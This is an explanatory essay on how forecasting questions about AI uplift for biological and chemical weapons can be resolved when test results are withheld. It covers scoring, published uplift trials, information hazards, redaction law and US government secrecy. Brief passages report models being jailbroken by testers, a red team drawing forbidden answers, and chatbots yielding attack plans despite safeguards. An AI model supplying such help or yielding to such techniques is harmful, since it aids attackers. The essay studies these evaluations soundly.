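# Resolving forecasting questions about AI uplift when the findings are withheld as information hazards

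## Forecasting questions, uplift studies and information hazards

A forecasting question concerns an uncertain event and has written rules for settling it. People answer with probabilities, which are scored once the outcome is known. Nonprofits, companies and university researchers sponsor such questions on topics where good data are scarce. One such topic is uplift, the extra success a person has at a harmful task with an AI system, compared with a stated baseline such as internet access alone. Governments and AI companies want to know early whether AI gives real help to people who want to make biological or chemical weapons or break into computers.

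The people who run the most informative tests often have good reasons to withhold the results, since publishing them might help an attacker. The answer to a forecasting question can then remain in a company's files or a classified archive while forecasters wait for it.

### The parts of a question

Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts from thousands of people, likens a question's resolution criteria, the written rules for how it resolves, to a legal contract. Forecasters accept the criteria by taking part, and the platform follows the text wherever it can, because two careful readers who interpret the criteria differently cannot both get a fair score.

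Most questions also name a resolution source, the document or body whose statement determines the answer, such as an official unemployment series. Questions have a date when forecasting opens, a date after which nobody can change a forecast, and usually a deadline for the event itself. They also need a resolver, the person or panel that applies the criteria. On Metaculus, the resolver is normally a staff administrator, but for a few unusually important questions the platform appoints a Resolution Council, a named individual or group with authority to decide.

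Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* urge question writers to add fallback criteria in case a source stops publishing. They also exclude most questions that would take an administrator more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, so the resolver usually reads what is public and does not investigate further. The guidelines also discourage questions that somebody could win by committing a harmful act, which is one reason to ask about a controlled study rather than an attack.

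A yes-or-no question on Metaculus usually resolves as YES or NO, but it can also be resolved as Ambiguous or annulled. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, either because reports conflict or because the available material doesn't address the point. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question's wording didn't account for them. Forecasters get no score in either case.

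The most familiar way to score forecasts comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure of forecast quality that weather forecasters could agree on. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the average of (p − x)² over all the questions a person answered, where p is the forecast probability of YES and x is 1 if the outcome is YES and 0 if it is NO. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always forecasts 50% gets 0.25. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance scores 0.04 if it doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

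Lower scores are better, and a forecaster minimizes her expected score by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is q and announces p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. For example, if she believes the chance is 20%, announcing 20% gives an expected score of 0.16, while announcing 5% to look confident gives 0.1825. However, her actual score cannot be calculated until the outcome, x, is known.

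### An uplift study in the open

To measure uplift, researchers have some people attempt a task with an AI system and others attempt it without one, then compare how many succeed. Most published studies of this kind test planning or information retrieval. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study conducted in a physical laboratory.

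The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. One group of 76 could use the ordinary internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and frontier models (the most capable at the time) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a stated goal for each task, but no protocol or teacher. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

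The five tasks modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core sequence: keeping cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

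The ratio of those rates is 0.79, but with only nine successes in the trial, this is very weak evidence that using AI lowers the success rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers later calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

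Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. It estimates a 1.42-fold effect of AI on a typical task of this sort, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than the registered one, but it uses far more of the data, and other measures point in the same direction. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the others reached the step. It seems most likely that the models of mid-2025 gave a modest benefit, too small for this trial to establish. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since both the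 models and people's skill with them keep changing.

In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) predicted that 12.0% of the internet group and 27.0% of the AI group would finish the core sequence, a ratio of 2.25. Because the results are public, anyone can see that both predicted rates were much too high and that the expected gap did not appear.

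Measured uplift depends heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some of them with up to 13 hours to work. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models available to novices in this study and in Hong and colleagues' study overlapped a good deal. Hong and colleagues suspect that hands-on skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are hard to convey in text. Both groups in their study rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

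### Why the tasks were harmless

Participants in the laboratory trial made nothing dangerous, because Hong and colleagues used non-pathogenic materials and kept the tasks biologically disconnected from one another. These were benign proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that stand in for dangerous ones because they need similar skills. They made the trial safer but less realistic, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate steps into one project.

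Researchers use proxies partly for safety and partly because of legal risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or who merely publish their findings, risk unintentionally breaking national security law. They may also breach the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Bengio and colleagues consider real-world uplift studies especially exposed to these risks, and say this is why researchers use proxies such as synthesising pharmaceuticals or culturing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, particularly data on states' use of AI.

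In the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators report their biological and chemical results in varying detail and sometimes withhold them entirely as too sensitive. Companies' trials of their own models are an example, since parts of them are public only in redacted form. Researchers therefore face a tradeoff. A test that only loosely resembles weapons work is easy to publish but hard to interpret, while a closer test would be more informative but outsiders would be less likely to see the results.

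Publication is not automatic even when a study uses a harmless proxy. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' paper before authorising it. The board was considering a result of 5.2% against 6.6%, and it is unknown whether it would have authorised publication if the 5.2% had been 40%.

### Hazardous detail and attention hazard

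The boxed passage lists information hazards as another obstacle, alongside law and treaties. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines one as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper catalogues these hazards but does not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so it provides terms for arguments about secrecy but does not settle them.

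Two of his categories matter most for uplift. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In an uplift study, the equivalent would be details such as the participants' conversations with the model or the exact step at which its advice kept them from failing. An attention hazard can arise without any such details. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless methods, and pointing to a potent one shortens the search, even if every fact about it is already published.

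An editor can cut detail out of a report, but attention hazard is harder to remove because the conclusion itself can draw attention to something dangerous. From the finding "Novices with this model finished that workflow twice as often", a reader learns no technique but still learns where to look. Bostrom also worries that merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to try it.

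How much this weighs against a bare yes or no is open to argument. The general idea that AI might help novices with biological weapons is already public. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards and said publicly that they could not rule out such help. Another statement to that effect probably adds little risk, but one that named a particular agent or technique could add a lot. Bostrom would dispute the first point, since he thinks further discussion of a known idea can make it more salient. But he also observes that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A conspicuous refusal to publish an uplift result could have a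 similar effect.

### A running question

Take an invented question. *Will a controlled study completed by 31 December 2027 find that novices with a frontier model complete a weapons-relevant laboratory workflow at least twice as often as novices with internet access only?*

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the kind of study that could resolve the question, but its ratio of 0.79 would not have produced a YES. The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues easily exceeds the factor of two, but it would not count because no participant worked in a laboratory. "Weapons-relevant" has to include benign proxies, or hardly any openly run study could qualify. The question must also define "find" by stating whether a ratio above two is enough or the difference must also be statistically significant. If eleven people in the AI group had finished the core sequence instead of four, the ratio would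 have been 2.17, but the difference would not have been significant on the trial's own statistical test (P of about 0.1).

If the author fixes all that, the question passes the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus recommends and credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. To pass, a question must be one that a clairvoyant could answer definitively. She could look into every university laboratory, company server and government archive, find the studies that finished in time, and read off the ratios. The wording doesn't require anyone to publish, so she would report the ground truth, meaning what researchers found, whether or not it is public.

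The resolver has no such powers. With public documents and perhaps a quarter of an hour, he can establish only whether somebody has publicly reported a qualifying result, which is a different question. Metaculus distinguishes questions about what a particular body states from questions about the actual truth that use a source as an acceptable approximation. For example, a question about American deaths from COVID-19 relies on figures from the Centers for Disease Control. That approximation is acceptable because the agency publishes the number whether it is high or low. The holder of an uplift result may decide whether to publish it based on what it shows, and a large effect gives the strongest reason to withhold it.

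Publication delay can separate the two questions even when nothing is deliberately withheld. Participants in the laboratory trial finished on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, so the data existed for almost six months before the public had a result. If forecasters had been asked whether the study would find a doubling, with a deadline of 31 December 2025, the outcome would have been fixed by the deadline, but the resolver would have had no published result to check.

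The chance of a publicly reported YES is the chance that a study finds a doubling, multiplied by the chance that such a finding becomes public in time. Suppose two forecasters put the first chance at 30% and the second at 40%. One reads the question literally and forecasts 30%, while the other considers what the resolver will be able to see and forecasts 12%, even though they hold the same beliefs about AI, laboratories and the habits of the people who run the studies.

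## What developers and study authors leave out

Most findings are only partly published, although the two forecasters treated publication as all or nothing. The people who hold the findings may black out passages, give a result without the method needed to interpret it, describe a test without its outcome, or never mention a study at all. The resolver can see that a passage is blacked out, but has no sign that an unannounced study exists.

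### Two studies from early 2024

Two of the earliest uplift studies appeared within weeks of each other, and their authors made different choices about what to leave out. The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still face the same choice.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. Experts gave each plan two ratings from 1 to 9, one for biological feasibility and one for operational feasibility. RAND combined the ratings by taking the square root of their product, so a plan rated high on one and very low on the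 other scored low overall.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. With so few teams, the 0.22 gap is not statistically significant (P = 0.64), and Mouton and colleagues estimate that they would have needed a sample ten times larger to establish a difference that small. They published the scores for each scenario, so a reader can redo the comparison. They also printed excerpts from four troubling conversations, after removing anything from the prompts that showed how the team had obtained its answers. They judged that the answers mostly repeated what was already online.

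RAND's researchers did not name the two models because they thought that results or quotations tied to one product might mislead readers about how risky it was, not because the names were hazardous. The result could have resolved a forecasting question about language models in general, but not one about a named model.

Readers also got only excerpts from the conversation logs, so they can't check RAND's explanation for one result. RAND added a team skilled at getting models to answer forbidden questions, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 in the exercise. After studying the logs and talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues credited the plan's biology to diligent reading of academic papers, not to the model. They may well be right. The score is also shaky, because only four experts graded that plan instead of eight, and they skipped the joint discussion that lowered the other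 plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) covers a larger sample, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants completed five written tasks on the stages of creating a biological threat. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although it notes that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only measure.

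OpenAI published its scores and statistical tests but withheld the list of tasks and the grading rubric as information hazards, apart from one sample task with a few criteria. It also published a sample GPT-4 answer with parts redacted. Participants signed non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as concerning and counted how many people reached it. Readers can check that count, but they can't tell what a person who scores 8 is able to do.

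OpenAI deliberately kept the number of participants in its study low because each one would learn something about biological threats. Cost and time limited the number further. With 100 participants, the study could detect only very large effects. Some of the uncertainty in the result therefore comes from caution about information hazards, and later disclosure can't remove it.

The two reports reached somewhat different conclusions. RAND concluded that attack planning was beyond the abilities of 2023 models, while OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI suggests that its unrestricted model, larger sample, different rubric and use of individuals instead of teams may explain the difference. Outsiders can't test this without the tasks and the full rubric. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either study as conclusive because the design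 of each could have greatly affected its result.

### A ratio without its rubric

The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its tests of the model, includes a result that looks much more like an answer to a forecasting question. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric that Anthropic has not published.

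The internet group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Anthropic gives the ratios to the internet group's average as 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's analysis, a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out danger and released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

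The upper line puzzled Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. Five times the 25% scored without AI is 125%. If the top score is 100%, the largest possible ratio is 4, and no group could have reached the level that Anthropic associated with significant risk. The card also gives the upper line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg guess that this is (a − c)/a, where a is the score with AI and c is the score without it. The guess fits, because a ratio of 5 gives 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The same formula would put Opus 4 at about 0.60, but it doesn't show what the maximum score is.

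Anthropic attaches ±13 percentage points to both averages but does not explain there what the figure measures. If it is a margin of error, taking the averages at opposite ends of their ranges gives ratios from about 1.3 to 6.3, from a small effect to well above the upper line. If it is the spread among individual participants, the averages are much more precise.

A rubric score is also different from a success rate. Anthropic reports that all participants hit critical failures. If success means a plan without a critical failure, nobody in either group succeeded, so there is no ratio of success rates. The ratio of average scores in the same trial is 2.53. A question about how often people complete a task could therefore resolve differently from one about how well they do it, even on the same data, and an outsider without the rubric can't convert one measure into the other.

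Deloitte has also updated the rubric. Under the new version, Anthropic puts the uplift of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 1.53. To compare that with a figure from the old version, a reader would need to know how much of the difference came from the change in grading.

### The system cards of 2026

Anthropic has continued to run human trials. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a virology uplift trial, and its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial". By the summer of 2026, however, the hardest judgements in its cards were about experts and well-funded groups rather than novices.

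Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, from June 2026, covers Fable 5, which is for general use, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model that lacks some of the safeguards and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers but had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and it called this a "much less clear judgment". A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 placed that model above the lower threshold, for known weapons, and below the higher one. In its public summary, Anthropic bases its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5.5 partly on the model being less capable on most tests than Claude Opus 5.5, which does not reach the higher thresholds.

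These conclusions don't supply the ratio in the running question. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. A developer that assumes this and adds matching safeguards has less reason to pay for another trial with novices, so it may never measure the uplift.

Outsiders can still learn something from the public evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that this later version of Mythos probably does not cross the higher threshold. It also notes that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three commenting on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence. It estimates that the human comparison group in an automated test on designing RNA sequences had two to ten times the model's resources,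 which could make the model look weaker than it is. Confirming this would require more information about the test.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover its models as a group, and some of the deletions in these are visible. The contents list of the February 2026 report includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of that report on automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five passages that the reviewers could read and the public could not. Readers of the public version can't judge how much the missing material matters.

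A change of wording can be harder to notice than a deletion. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant uplift but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Someone who saw only "not reached" before and after the change could easily think both results came from the same test.

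### Tests without results and studies without announcements

Other developers have disclosed less. Ho and Berg compared eight of them in June 2025. Meta reported that it had tested its Llama 4 models for chemical and biological risks, but gave almost no detail except that the tests included red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. xAI wrote in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four biological tests, but had not disclosed whether it used them. Ho and Berg found no information on biological testing from Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

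A July 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists one human uplift trial for Anthropic and "None" for six other developers. OpenAI is one of the six, but it had published its GPT-4 trial eighteen months earlier, so its entry presumably refers to newer models. "None" could mean that a company ran no trial or that it ran one without disclosing it. Anthropic may also have run more than one trial, since it elsewhere mentions "several controlled trials" of acquisition planning.

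### Transcripts in the hands of reporters

Private test results can also reach the public through the press. Scientists who had probed chatbots for dangerous answers, some of them hired by AI companies, shared more than a dozen conversations with The New York Times. The resulting article, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026), leaves out information for several reasons. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had tested a model before its release, asked the newspaper to omit the name of a pathogen and other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. He also would not name the chatbot because he had a confidentiality agreement with its maker. Another scientist withheld his own name because he feared professional reprisal. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared some conversations but held back others that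 he considered too dangerous.

The reporters showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The companies replied that the conversations lacked the detail needed to cause harm. Google's biologists judged that the Gemini conversations contained only public and harmless information. Readers can't settle this disagreement because it depends on details that the newspaper had good reason to leave out.

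Even full transcripts would not have shown whether there was uplift, because nobody attempted the same tasks with the internet alone. RAND's researchers designed their exercise to avoid this kind of evidence, in which experts collect alarming answers but don't measure what those answers add to other sources.

### Why a gap does not reveal its motive

Relman gave one reason for withholding the pathogen and another for withholding the chatbot. Developers seldom explain individual omissions so clearly.

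| Source | Published | Withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Scores for each scenario, excerpts from conversations | Names of the models | Avoiding misconceptions about particular models |
| OpenAI | Scores, statistical tests, one sample task | Full task list and rubric | Information hazard |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Group averages, ratios, thresholds for the trial | Rubric, some results and thresholds from other tests | A general statement that some material is sensitive |
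| The New York Times | Descriptions of conversations, experts' reactions | A pathogen, a chatbot's name | Fear of inspiring an attack, a confidentiality agreement |

There are strong reasons to withhold a rubric. A guide to grading weapons plans is close to an answer key, since it lists the necessary steps and explains how to recognise a correct one. OpenAI warned its participants that what they produced could help an attacker even if it all came from open sources. Anthropic also shares its complete assessment with its outside testing partners, so some people outside the company can check what the public can't see. Another reason to keep test questions private is that if they end up in a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model was trained on the answers.

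Developers may also withhold findings for reasons other than information hazards. They may want to protect a costly test or details of an unreleased product, or they may find the result embarrassing. Their lawyers may worry about the national security laws and weapons conventions that Bengio and colleagues describe. Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to underreport dangerous capabilities, or to test for them too little, because a worrying result can lead to safety measures that interfere with their business.

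Several of these motives can apply at once, since a very high uplift ratio would be both hazardous to publish and bad for the developer's reputation. Asking the developer doesn't settle which motive explains the omission, because "public safety" is the most respectable answer whatever the real reason. Even an honest developer may be unable to explain a hazard fully without pointing readers towards it.

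Ho and Berg accept that hazard explains some of the secrecy but doubt that it explains all of it. System cards also omit details that seem useless to an attacker, such as the range of possible scores in Anthropic's trial or whether OpenAI's red-teamers for its o3 model were experts. Developers often say too little about how hard their testers tried to draw out a model's full abilities, though that information also seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

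The argument is convincing about those details, but it does not establish why developers left them out. Developers could have left the same gaps because they were rushed or because they wanted to hide something. Anthropic, whose scoring scale Ho and Berg criticise, had also reported more biological tests than any other developer in their comparison, including the result that led it to tighten its safeguards. RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute, the outside bodies that Ho and Berg would rather trust, have also left gaps by publishing tests of models they did not name. Still, outsiders have their strongest claim to the harmless details, because developers can't plausibly cite hazard as a reason to withhold them.

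### What the law lets developers redact

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. The risks covered include expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of any redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

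The act helps somewhat to separate the motives, because a developer has to give a ground for what it cuts and embarrassment is not on that list. It is only of limited use to a resolver, however, because a developer need not explain a redaction if the explanation would reveal the secret. The act also requires only summaries, so a developer that never includes its rubric or sample size in one has no redaction to explain. It does not require anyone to run an uplift study. Anthropic's updated safety policy similarly requires the company to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, according to a news item on Webull, a trading platform.

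New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 let developers redact their safety protocols to protect public safety, trade secrets, privacy and information the law makes confidential. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's, so its redaction rules should work similarly.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice tell regulators more than they tell the public. They give the European Commission's AI Office a model report on each model that poses systemic risk, redacted only where national security law requires it. They publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but developers may remove anything that would undermine their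 safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could therefore have the ratio that a forecasting question asks about even if the summary available to the resolver omits it.

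## What government testing keeps secret

The AI Office depends on what developers send it. The American and British governments also test models themselves, often before public release and sometimes with the safeguards weakened, so they may have results that are not in any company document. Anyone waiting for such a result needs to know whether officials have classified it or withheld it without classifying it, because that determines who can release it.

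### Classified or merely confidential

In the United States, a result becomes classified when an authorized official decides that its release could damage national security. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, limits that authority. The government must own, produce or control the information, the information must belong to a listed category such as weapons of mass destruction, and the official must be able to describe the damage. Officials may not classify something merely to avoid embarrassment. Not every document needs a new decision, because people who write up the scores from a classified test normally have to copy its marking onto their report.

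Once a result is classified, neither the testers nor the company whose model they tested can publish it. Only the official who classified it, a successor or superior, or someone with specific authority can declassify it. If the official can't name an earlier release date, the result stays classified for ten years by default, and for as long as 25. Few forecasting questions stay open that long. Information also remains classified after a leak, so officials who know the answer still can't confirm it.

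A confidential result has no classification marking. ("Confidential" has its everyday meaning here, although it is also the official name of the lowest level of classification.) A contract may forbid its holders to publish it, the result may contain trade secrets, or officials may just prefer not to release it. A White House spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

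A developer can also waive confidentiality and publish its test results in a system card. Anyone can request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. A requester can ask for any parts that can be separated from the exempt material, and for an index giving the legal ground for withholding each document, as the nonprofit Protect Democracy did in *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026).

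A resolver can use the index to estimate how long to wait. The company concerned may still choose to publish confidential commercial information withheld under Exemption 4, but it can't release classified information withheld under Exemption 1. A trial that a developer pays for and runs itself normally falls outside the classification system, even if the developer keeps it secret.

### The American centre that stopped publishing

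The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models for national security risks. It used to publish some of its results with figures. In autumn 2025 its parent institute, NIST, issued a press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get round the models' refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A resolver could settle a question from that release in a few minutes.

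The result was easy to publish, though. The president's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and the commerce secretary took the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". The release mentions no similar instruction for American models. Officials probably would not have promoted a finding that an American model gave novices real help with a weapon.

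CAISI tested American models too. By May 2026 it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that month it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and developers supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards. This count is of little use to a forecaster because it doesn't show how many evaluations concerned biology or whether any compared people with and without AI.

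The announcement of the new agreements soon disappeared from the department's website. White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI, according to a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story that ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. More importantly, the story reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect.

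The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, so the exact instruction is uncertain. There is little doubt about the halt itself, because Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reported it in July, and the Associated Press did in November. CAISI kept testing, so evidence continued to accumulate that the public could no longer see. A question that named CAISI's reports as its resolution source would have lost that source, even though the event it asked about could still occur.

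### A review that nobody has to mention

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Two parts matter to forecasters. First, agencies must build a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination. Second, agencies must design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to covered models, subject to nondisclosure requirements, for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

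The classified benchmark covers only cyber. The order does not mention biology or chemistry, so nothing in it would classify the kind of laboratory trial in the running question. Officials could still classify a government-run trial under the general rules, and the halt at CAISI was not limited to cyber.

Agencies are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it is unclear who decides what is appropriate. Senator Budd took the order to mean that the NSA director decides, in a letter asking about the publication halt (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The order assigns "such a determination" to the director right after mentioning both the threshold and the sharing, so the phrase could refer to either. No one has a duty to tell the public under either reading.

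Officials finished the framework around the start of August and decided not to publish it. Fortune reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that companies at a White House meeting that week agreed to the arrangement, but that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he saw none "to hide how the program works".

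His distinction holds up well against the usual argument that disclosure is hazardous. Test questions, like a developer's rubric, are worth keeping private. It is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from learning that a review took place, who has to approve it, or whether a company may publish the outcome. Those procedural facts are very useful to a forecaster because they show whether an answer will ever appear.

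Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* from September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". His statement would resolve a question about whether OpenAI took part, but not one about what the reviewers found. Because disclosure is optional, a resolver can't infer from another company's silence that it didn't take part.

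Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September to obtain the framework and related records. The first release came within two weeks, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance in its 132 pages, as Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director sent a second response, which withheld all 30 records it covered. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal.

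The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under Exemption 1, saying disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is a little surprising given the spokesperson's remark about unclassified material. The document may always have had classified passages, or officials may have classified it later. Classification matters because a court can order an agency to release an unclassified record that fits no other exemption, but judges usually defer to the executive on what is properly classified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

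Another 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the partners that could use "a covered model" before release. The government claimed national security for these, and also commercial confidentiality because it had drawn the partners from the companies' customer lists. A company might agree to publish its own list, but the national security claim would remain.

Those entries also show that the messages run from 25 June to 17 September, which suggests that officials had treated at least one model as covered by then. From the index alone, a resolver might reasonably have answered YES to a question about whether the government would designate any covered frontier model by the end of September, but could not have named the model or given its score.

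Officials had told CAISI to stop publishing temporarily while they carried out the order. By November, three months after they finished the framework, it still had not resumed, and the halt seemed fairly permanent. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

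In October Trump had also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). Neither change requires anyone to publish test results.

Other parts of the federal government could still publish. On 18 November, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that investigators at the Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of Congress, had developed detailed attack plans with four well-known chatbots despite the chatbots' safeguards. This is a serious finding about safeguards, and it could help resolve a question about whether they would fail a government test. Resolving a question about uplift would also require knowing how well the investigators could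 have done without the chatbots.

### What the British institute publishes

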